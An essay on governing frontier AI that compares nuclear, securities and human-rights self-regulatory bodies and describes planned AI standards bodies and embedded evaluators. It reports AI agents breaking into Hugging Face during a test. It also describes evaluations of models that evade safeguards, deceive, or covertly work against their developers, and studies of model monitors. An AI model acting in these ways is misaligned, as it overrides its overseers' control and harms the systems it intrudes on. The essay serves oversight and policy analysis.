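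INPO can't fine or close a plant, but the NRC can do both. Rees considers the threat of NRC action essential to INPO's influence, and events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania support his view. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

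### Why the utilities shared so much

When INPO began, most utilities were monopolies in their own territories, and state officials set their prices. A utility therefore lost no customers by teaching its neighbour to run a reactor better. Another accident, however, would have hurt all of them, making them "hostages of each other," in the words of Rees's title. Three Mile Island had brought expensive new requirements for the whole industry and turned many people against nuclear power. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers.

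INPO kept operating after many states began letting power plants compete in the late 1990s. Separate territories may have helped it start, but it evidently didn't need them to survive. Competing plants still sell identical electricity, so advice about maintaining a valve doesn't help a rival make a better product. In AI, a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful to customers, so sharing it could help a rival.

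Offshore oil is perhaps a closer comparison. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling, though it recognised that oil companies compete and might not want to share proprietary information. It also thought the American Petroleum Institute (API) was the wrong home for the new body because API lobbies for the industry. The companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside API anyway. AI companies could easily make the same mistake, since they also lobby on the rules that a standards body would write.

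### What peer review achieved

American reactors ran much better after INPO began. Around 1980 they generated a little under 60% of the electricity they could have produced at constant full power. Since the early 2000s they have generated about 90%, and emergency shutdowns have become far rarer.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and plants gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and the consolidation of ownership to a further 10% improvement in operating performance. INPO covered every plant from the start, so nobody can compare its members with similar plants that had no peer review.

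Peer review also missed at least one serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the cooling water. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant during the years when the corrosion was building up.

### FINRA: self-regulation among competitors

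In 1938 Congress allowed stockbroking firms, which compete for the same clients, to form associations that would police their members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. One such association, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), took its present form in 2007. It is a private non-profit organisation, but almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join, and more than 3,000 belong.

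FINRA's members fund it through fees based on their revenue, trading and staff numbers. Its examiners can demand a firm's books and records and require the firm's employees to testify. FINRA can bar a broker who refuses from the industry, whereas an outside AI evaluator can usually only complain if a developer refuses a request. The examiners are FINRA's own employees, so a firm doesn't have to open its books to people who will return to a competitor. An AI body would probably need to employ its own examiners too, rather than use visiting peers as INPO does.

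FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Its rule changes generally need SEC approval after a public comment period. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in a free database, whereas the public cannot look up a reactor's INPO rating.

The record is mixed. Bernard Madoff ran his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008, from a firm that belonged to FINRA. FINRA pointed out that the fraud took place in an advisory business outside its authority, and the SEC, which did have authority, had missed it too. But a review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had missed repeated warnings about another large fraud, run by Allen Stanford.

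In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database and found that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Publishing FINRA's records made this research possible but didn't stop firms from hiring offenders.

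FINRA's power to expel members has also been challenged as unconstitutional. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power without supervision. A private AI body that could keep a developer out of the American market would face a similar challenge, and far more money would be at stake.

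### Hassabis's proposal

Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. It called on the United States to create a standards body with federal oversight, modeled on FINRA. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire excellent researchers and pay for large amounts of computing.

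The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would apply these rules to foreign and open models as well as American commercial ones, and exempt models below the thresholds.

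Reviewers would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. They would also check whether models that act on their own try to get around safeguards or show signs of deception. The body would help develop a market of third-party auditors to help with this work. It would update the tests, perhaps quarterly, and at first consult the developers about them. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

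Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Neither INPO nor FINRA does anything comparable.

The table compares his proposal with the two older bodies.

| | INPO | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every operator of a commercial US reactor | Almost every firm selling securities to the public | Developers of frontier models, voluntarily at first |
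| Who does the checking | INPO staff and peers from other utilities | FINRA employees | The body's staff, federal agencies and outside auditors |
| What the public learns | Almost nothing | Rules and disciplinary records | Not specified |
| Strongest consequence | A poor rating, with higher premiums | Expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once tests become mandatory |
| Government behind it | NRC | SEC | A federal overseer, not named |

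A review before release would be a large improvement on the few days some evaluators have had, but it would come too late to prevent harm that a model causes inside the company or during testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. An AI body that reviewed only models awaiting release could have a blind spot like the one FINRA had with Madoff's advisory business.

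### What the proposal leaves open

The Council on Foreign Relations published a critique nine days after Hassabis's plan. Its experts thought that a body like FINRA could be reasonable but that the plan left the hardest decisions for later. They compared industry funding with how credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, through fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA reduces this problem by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives, though public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Hassabis asks for independent experts but doesn't say how many, or who would choose them.

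Access is also uncertain. A developer could pay its share and still refuse to provide a model, or threaten to withdraw both funding and access. The Council's experts propose a single multi-year agreement covering both, including access to models the company uses only internally. This would make it harder for a developer to punish the body for an unwelcome result, although it could still refuse to renew the agreement.

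The Council's experts see a security problem that FINRA has never had. A body that tests every leading model before release would hold information that foreign intelligence services would badly want. It could leak dangerous information if it guarded its secrets too loosely, or become an arm of the intelligence agencies if they took charge. The experts suggest three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the tiers settled before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more when the limits are vague.

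According to the critique, allied governments would also be unlikely to accept an American body funded by American companies. The critique proposes reserving seats for those governments and for public-interest groups, and protecting funding to study effects such as loss of privacy. These changes would bring the body closer to a multi-stakeholder design, but the extra work could distract it from the severe risks Hassabis wants it to test for.

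Finally, the Council's experts argue that the science of testing is too immature for a simple pass mark. Models change after a test, and results often come without any statement of uncertainty. The experts would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one point in time. But a company can follow an approved process and still produce something dangerous, as Boeing did with MCAS, so process certificates shouldn't replace tests of the model.

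### From a White House draft to a private body

The proposal came when the White House was already divided. In May 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, persuaded him to scrap an order that would have required an extended government review of AI models. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that this upset Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led cyberattacks on banks, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. Trump signed another version on 2 June. It made cooperation with the government voluntary and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

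Officials still intervened over particular models. In June, export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI, at the government's request, made significant changes to another model before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. They had reason to prefer a predictable process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic broadly agreed on independent testing before release.

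*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal, reports that Bessent helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like regulator that would report to the SEC, and that Wiles was reviewing the plan in July. The plan would have let the AI and financial industries help set safety standards. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC would have been an odd choice of supervisor because it specialises in protecting investors, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

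Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have a body working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if issued, the order would have been a weak basis for compulsory membership, because FINRA's powers come from an act of Congress.

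Public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped stop the draft, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

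SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some of those involved doubted that the center had enough resources.

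Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes SAFA as modelled on FINRA. However, SAFA would not be backed by a regulator like the SEC, which gives FINRA much of its authority, or the NRC in the nuclear industry. Members could follow SAFA's rules only while they found them convenient, and could leave if they disliked them.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law to change this. The three companies had signed a separate White House accord in September that included external audits, but it was also voluntary. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, though *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI. On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would include independent audits and let the government block training or releases. He argued that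 only a law could ensure every company complied.

### Capture

A body that companies pay for and help to run may put those companies' interests first. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, did this in the 1990s. In 1994, two economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market the association owned, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at the expense of the dealers' customers. The SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police its members, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

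The case also shows why a public supervisor matters. The SEC could investigate the association and make it change, a power nobody would have over SAFA. Among other reforms, the SEC required the association to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry.

Defenders of industry-run bodies can point out that government regulators are also vulnerable to industry influence. FAA managers, for example, overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. An industry-run body that offers competitive salaries might have better technical judgement than an agency that relies on developers to explain their own models. INPO's experience suggests that companies can be tough on one another when they expect an accident at one to hurt them all.

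I doubt that last point would hold as well for AI.

A serious AI accident would probably bring new rules for every developer, but no law requires developers to share the cost, as reactor operators must after a nuclear accident. A company might also expect to gain customers from a rival's failure.

The choice of leaders could create further conflicts of interest. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be SAFA's chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, though the planners had not yet contacted everyone on their list. Both know the subject well, but if SAFA accredits auditors, Barnes could end up advising the body that decides whether to accredit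 METR. Christiano has ties to OpenAI, which SAFA would oversee. They would at least need to stay out of decisions about METR and OpenAI, respectively.

### Barriers to new entrants

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan for mandatory audits and other controls "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while companies with many small custom models cannot. Suppose a review costs $20 million in staff time and computing. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $200 million.

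Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier, including most of the small models Sacks has in mind. The exemption would do less for a new company that reaches the frontier with little revenue. Charging larger firms more, as FINRA does, would spread the cost of running the body, but the newcomer would still have to prepare for the review. Larger members could pay for the body to lend it staff and testing tools.

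Exempting all small models would also be risky. Safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and modify, since users can remove their safeguards. A threshold based on a model's capabilities is therefore better than one based on its developer's size, but whoever chooses the benchmarks decides which competitors have to submit to review.

This is a particular problem for SAFA. Its planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, but its standards could apply to them later, once their models became capable enough. They could then face rules that three competitors had written without them. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Under his approach, the public would have to rely on the self-assessments that external audits are supposed to check,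 but his competitors still wouldn't be neutral judges of Meta's models.

### Antitrust

American competition law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety purpose doesn't automatically excuse them. In the 1970s, an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped draft an interpretation of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' safety code. The interpretation implied that a device from a smaller rival, Hydrolevel, was unsafe, and the executive's company used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or profited from it.

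In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut off their telephone connections to two outside dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. An AI standards body could make a similar mistake if a member's employee helped to fail a competitor's model. Using its own examiners, as FINRA does, would reduce that danger, as would publishing its criteria and allowing appeals. Since the 1963 ruling, courts have protected some arrangements between brokers from antitrust claims because the SEC actively supervised them. SAFA could not rely on that protection without a government supervisor.

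The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Sharing reports of safety incidents or developing a common test is fairly easy to defend, as long as they don't exchange prices or product plans. Refusing to deal with an auditor that SAFA hasn't accredited would be riskier, because it could shut a competent firm out of the market. An agreement to delay new models would be riskier still, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they offer customers.

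The companies could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it intended to challenge their plan. If a standards organisation notifies the authorities of its work, a 2004 law also limits the damages it has to pay, but the law does not protect the companies taking part. Neither route would give the companies full immunity, and the authorities might not be sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal competition law alongside the Justice Department, has warned companies against using safety concerns to obtain rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

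Legislation would be a firmer basis, especially for the coordinated slowdown Hassabis wants to keep available. Amodei's November proposals include a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. If the leading companies agreed privately on such a pause, they could face an antitrust case, and any company outside the agreement could overtake them. A pause required by Congress would avoid both problems because the companies and their competitors would all be following the law.

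## A voluntary multi-stakeholder body in technology: the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is a voluntary body in which outsiders vote on technology companies' conduct. Its four groups of members are technology companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors. Google, which is helping to plan the standards body SAFA, already belongs to GNI. The board judges how the companies respond when governments demand users' data or order them to remove content or restrict communications. Much of the evidence is confidential, which makes GNI a close precedent for a mixed board overseeing AI developers.

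GNI's founders were responding largely to events in China. Yahoo had given the authorities data that led to the arrest and conviction of the journalist Shi Tao, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later recalled that by 2006 trust between internet companies and human rights groups was "at an all-time low" (EFF, 2013). EFF took part in months of negotiations before GNI launched in 2008. In its principles, GNI accepts that companies have to obey local law, but asks them to interpret government demands narrowly and limit the harm to users.

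### Who governs GNI

Under the *Governance Charter* of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), the board has up to six seats for companies, three for non-governmental organisations, two for academics and one for an investor. An independent chair also votes. Each group selects its own representatives. *Filling the governance gap*, a comparison of similar bodies, found that most of them give each group the same number of seats, while GNI gives companies half the seats. Companies pay annual dues, while the other members pay only a nominal amount.

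The Global Network Initiative's *Board of Directors* lists directors from Meta, Google, Nokia, Orange and Microsoft. GNI assesses all five companies, so a director who judges another company this year may later need that company's vote.

### How an assessment works

A new company reports on itself after a year of membership. After that, an outside assessor reviews it every two to three years. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes the current procedure. GNI's Accountability Committee, whose members come from all four groups, accredits organisations that can show they are independent and competent. Their staff attend training, and each organisation signs a contract with GNI. A company can then choose any accredited assessor and negotiate the fee with it.

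The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* explains that for 12 months after an assessment, the assessor may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. Because assessments are at least two years apart, the same assessor could still return for the next one. Assessors therefore have some of the same reasons to please their clients as Gujarat's pollution auditors did under the old system. If a member raises a new concern about an assessor's independence, GNI's board can rule on it by a simple majority.

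The assessor first reviews the company's procedures and then examines particular cases, typically eight. Suppose a ministry orders a company to block an opposition party's page. In the review of procedures, the assessor would check whether the company requires such orders in writing, with a legal basis. In a case study, the assessor would trace how this order was handled, including whether the ministry followed the country's own law and whether the company managed to narrow or challenge the order. Assessors read internal documents and interview people who dealt with the case. GNI suggests at least two cases on freedom of expression, two on privacy and two on how the company looks for risks in advance. The cases should include demands the company resisted as well as ones it obeyed.

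GNI's non-company members nominate cases, so a human rights group can put forward an incident that the company would rather not discuss. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but if they reject a nomination, the assessor has to name the case in the report and explain why they left it out. This safeguard is useful, but a company can still keep a damaging case out of the detailed review.

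The company may also write the first draft of most answers and case studies. The assessor then checks them, asks for more evidence where necessary and takes responsibility for the report. Only the assessor may draft certain parts, including the comments on each case and the recommendations. This division of work saves money, but it lets the company frame the events first.

### What the company can withhold

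A company can withhold information from its assessor if the law forbids disclosure, or to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, contractual commitments or its competitive position. It must describe these limits as specifically as it can. The assessor needs the company's permission to include non-public information in the report, and the company has two opportunities to correct the draft and remove confidential material.

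The report then goes to a task force drawn from the Accountability Committee, and the task force makes an initial decision for the board. At each stage, readers see less information than those at the stage before.

| Reader | What they see | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Internal documents and interviews with staff | Anything the company withholds on the grounds above |
| Task force and board | The assessor's report | Also anything the company removed from the report |
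| Public | The board's decision and mostly anonymous accounts of cases | Also any other non-public information the company does not agree to release |

Task force members can read the report on a secure website starting three weeks before their meeting, but they can't download or print it. They spend at least an hour on each company and can question both the company and the assessor. The assessor may not reveal anything confidential that isn't in the report, and members may not try to obtain it. GNI's antitrust lawyers review the report beforehand and attend the meeting, because competitors are reading about one another. A company also has a reason to remove commercial details that it might have shown to the NGOs alone, since its competitors will read the report.

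An NGO representative therefore has to judge a company without knowing everything the assessor knows. GNI mainly addresses this by requiring assessors to state whether they had enough access and to identify any withheld information that materially affected their work. The task force then knows that a gap exists and roughly how serious the assessor thinks it is. But its members still have to trust the opinion of an assessor chosen by the company.

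### How the board votes

The task force must decide whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time. If members can't reach a consensus, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the task force and at least half of each group. The company under assessment can't vote. The table applies these rules to the 12-member task force in GNI's template, assuming the assessed company has no seat on it.

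| Group | Votes | Fewest needed for a favourable decision | Enough to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| NGOs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole task force | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The companies can't clear a fellow company by themselves, because at least two NGOs, an academic and the investor must also agree. The investor alone can therefore block a favourable decision.

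An unfavourable decision is also hard to reach, because it appears to need the same majority. Even if all six non-company members voted for one, at least three companies would have to vote with them. The public toolkit has no rule for when neither a favourable nor an unfavourable decision gets the required majority.

The template also has no way to record that the evidence was insufficient. It has one box for a company that is making a good-faith effort and another for one that isn't. A member who feels unable to judge can abstain, but the two-thirds threshold counts every seat, so abstaining makes a favourable decision harder to reach, just as voting against it would. Members can attach a signed statement for the board, but the public does not see it. The board makes the final decision and can depart from the task force's view after meeting the task force's members. A mixed board for AI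 developers would do better to have a third verdict for inadequate evidence, and to publish that verdict when it applies.

If the assessor finds a compliance problem, the company must draw up a plan to correct it. The board can also place a company under special review, initially for 120 days, or expel it. These measures matter only to a company that wants to remain a member, because GNI can't fine anyone or order a company to disclose documents.

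### Thirty favourable decisions

In four completed rounds of assessments, GNI's board has never announced that a company failed. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reports that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all passed the first round. In the second, Global Network Initiative (2016) found Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo "compliant". The Global Network Initiative announced at the time of the third round, in 2018 and 2019, that the board had decided all 11 companies assessed were acting in good faith. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists the 11 companies.

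The Global Network Initiative's *Public Assessment Report* (2023) covers the fourth round, in which assessors reviewed 11 companies' policies and cases from October 2019 to October 2021. They read thousands of pages, conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. The board again found that every company was acting in good faith, and it recommended improvements. It has now reached favourable decisions in all 30 assessments, including repeat assessments of the same companies.

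Companies that volunteer for such a body may well be more careful than those that stay out. A company can also fix a problem before the vote. But the standard is lenient enough to allow serious mistakes, since a company can make a good-faith effort and still hand over data it should have protected. Outsiders can't tell from the published results how much each explanation contributes.

GNI acknowledges that its board can't determine whether a company responded properly to each of the thousands of government requests it receives every year. Eight cases would be too few for that even if the assessor picked them at random, and GNI deliberately looks for difficult or instructive ones. Such cases help assessors find weaknesses in a procedure, but estimating how often it fails would take a random sample, like the one used for the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

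A list of past recommendations and what each company did about them would be better evidence. Assessors already have to report this to GNI, but the public depends mainly on GNI's summary and the company's own account, whose format the company chooses.

### Why members left

EFF resigned on 10 October 2013, after leaked documents revealed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The companies could not tell other members about the secret orders they had received. EFF no longer felt able to sign joint statements that relied on what companies said about the security of their products. It also doubted that an audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly introduced.

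EFF objected that the law prevented the people with the relevant evidence from sharing it, not that the companies were acting in bad faith. It accepted that many in the industry disliked the government's interference, and it gave GNI much of the credit for making companies more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance. A different voting rule would not have removed this legal barrier, and the same problem could arise on an AI board if a government classified a model's test results.

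GNI tried to reduce the secrecy. It had already supported the companies' wish to disclose more in its statements, and six weeks after EFF left, it joined an open letter urging Congress to reform surveillance (the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013)). Reform might eventually have let companies speak more freely, but it could not fix the assessments then under way. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014) dates the full report on the first round to January 2014, only three months after EFF's departure.

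*Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticized GNI itself more directly. The Center objected to the terms on which GNI was admitting seven telecommunications companies, because it wanted members to settle what they expected of companies first. It argued that over the previous year the board had "retreated" from its commitment to examine whether companies complied with GNI's standards. It also thought that an annual budget of well under $1 million was too small for the job. When Human Rights in China, a founding member, left that July, it stressed the importance of meaningful compliance and rigorous accountability (HRIC, 2016).

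GNI's wording partly supports the complaint about compliance. In 2016 the board still called companies "compliant", although it defined this as making good-faith efforts. In its current toolkit, GNI tells companies to avoid terms such as "compliance" and "pass" when they announce their results. The change may seem to weaken the commitment, but the new wording is also more accurate, because the assessment never established that a company had followed the principles in every case.

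GNI defends confidentiality on the grounds that without it, companies would share less and members could not discuss sensitive cases in detail. The argument for confidentiality is good when a company has resisted an authoritarian government, since publicity could endanger its local staff. It is less persuasive when the information withheld is whether a company carried out a recommendation about its own procedures.

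GNI has since let more of its members take part in the reviews. In the fifth round, which began in July 2024, it gave the initial review to the Accountability Committee so that it could draw on a membership of more than 100 experts and organisations (Aung, 2024, *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations*). Previously, only board members had access (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Annual Report 2024*). The change should improve the questions companies face, but it doesn't give the public any more of the evidence.

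### Evidence from other voluntary schemes

GNI is one of many voluntary bodies that bring companies and their critics together to set standards. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reports the results of a decade of research into such multi-stakeholder initiatives by the non-profit MSI Integrity. It covers 40 initiatives that have a mixed governing body, set standards that apply across borders and affect human rights, and have some mechanism, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure, meant to ensure that members comply. GNI fits this description.

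MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment has failed". The people whose rights the schemes were supposed to protect seldom had a role in governing them, the schemes' methods were inadequate for detecting abuse, and victims got little help in obtaining a remedy. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, MSI Integrity still valued the schemes as places where companies and critics could learn from one another and build trust.

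GNI has some of the same weaknesses. NGOs speak for users on its board, but users don't choose them. In Prince William Sound, the affected groups appoint their own directors to a council that the law requires. GNI's charter promises a complaints procedure, but until one exists, GNI forwards each complaint to the company it concerns. If a journalist complained that Google had handed over her data, GNI would send the complaint to Google.

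MSI Integrity invited responses to its report in *Rethinking MSIs*, a series of articles it ran with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. One reply urged readers not to give up on the schemes too quickly, pointing out that the events of 2020, including the pandemic, had also exposed "fatal weaknesses of national and global governance". A scheme that often misses abuses may still be worth keeping if the government that would replace it is unable or unwilling to act. This argument applies particularly to GNI, because governments make the demands that it wants companies to resist, but it is a weaker defence of a voluntary scheme in a country that could pass and enforce a good law.

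MSI Integrity wanted more effective regulation, which can work together with voluntary initiatives. Aung notes that a recent EU law on companies' human rights and environmental duties lets companies use multi-stakeholder initiatives to help meet some of its requirements. GNI's assessors may also be able to rely on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act when they check how a large platform looks for human rights risks. That would avoid duplicate work, but some of those auditors declined to judge whether companies under investigation had met their risk duties. GNI's assessors would have to check such companies themselves.

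## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Global Network Initiative's assessors review a company every two to three years. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them for much longer periods, with access to internal systems and staff. Evaluators can learn far more this way than from a periodic review, but the two companies still have considerable influence over what the public learns.

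Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first to promise embedded evaluators, in a 12 September essay urging AI developers to slow down. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes them as the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match it and spoke of "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. By then, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed the public.

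Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that, in difficult negotiations over terms, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The next day, METR published the terms it wanted, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open in them. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

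### The White House Accord

Between the promises and the contracts, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They signed it on 29 September. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in ways nobody intended.
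2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems, much as an internal audit function would.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

Suppose a company's monitoring software overlooks an agent that is breaking into another firm's server. The internal team should discover the gap. If it doesn't, the external evaluator may still find it, and the board committee must then make sure someone fixes the software.

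The layers are sensible, but nobody has to build them well. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer with a brief review by a firm of its choice and keep the report to itself. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that laws might eventually be appropriate.

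OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its four assessors (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but it did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes the omission as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker of its two commitments.

### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

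The evaluators don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when a question is important enough. METR keeps the six-person team separate from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

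Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to the middle tier's.

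SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists freedom to publish among evaluators' needs, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. A review of biological risks could contain details that would help an attacker, but a right to redact those details would deal with that, so Anthropic doesn't need the power to stop the whole review.

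### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate subject. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims.

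METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its evaluators can question intermediate versions of the model and read records of what it did. METR sets its own priorities within that run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle to a second study, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

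Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models late in development. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. It may well make the models safer, but helping a developer debug its models is a different job from checking the developer's claims for the public.

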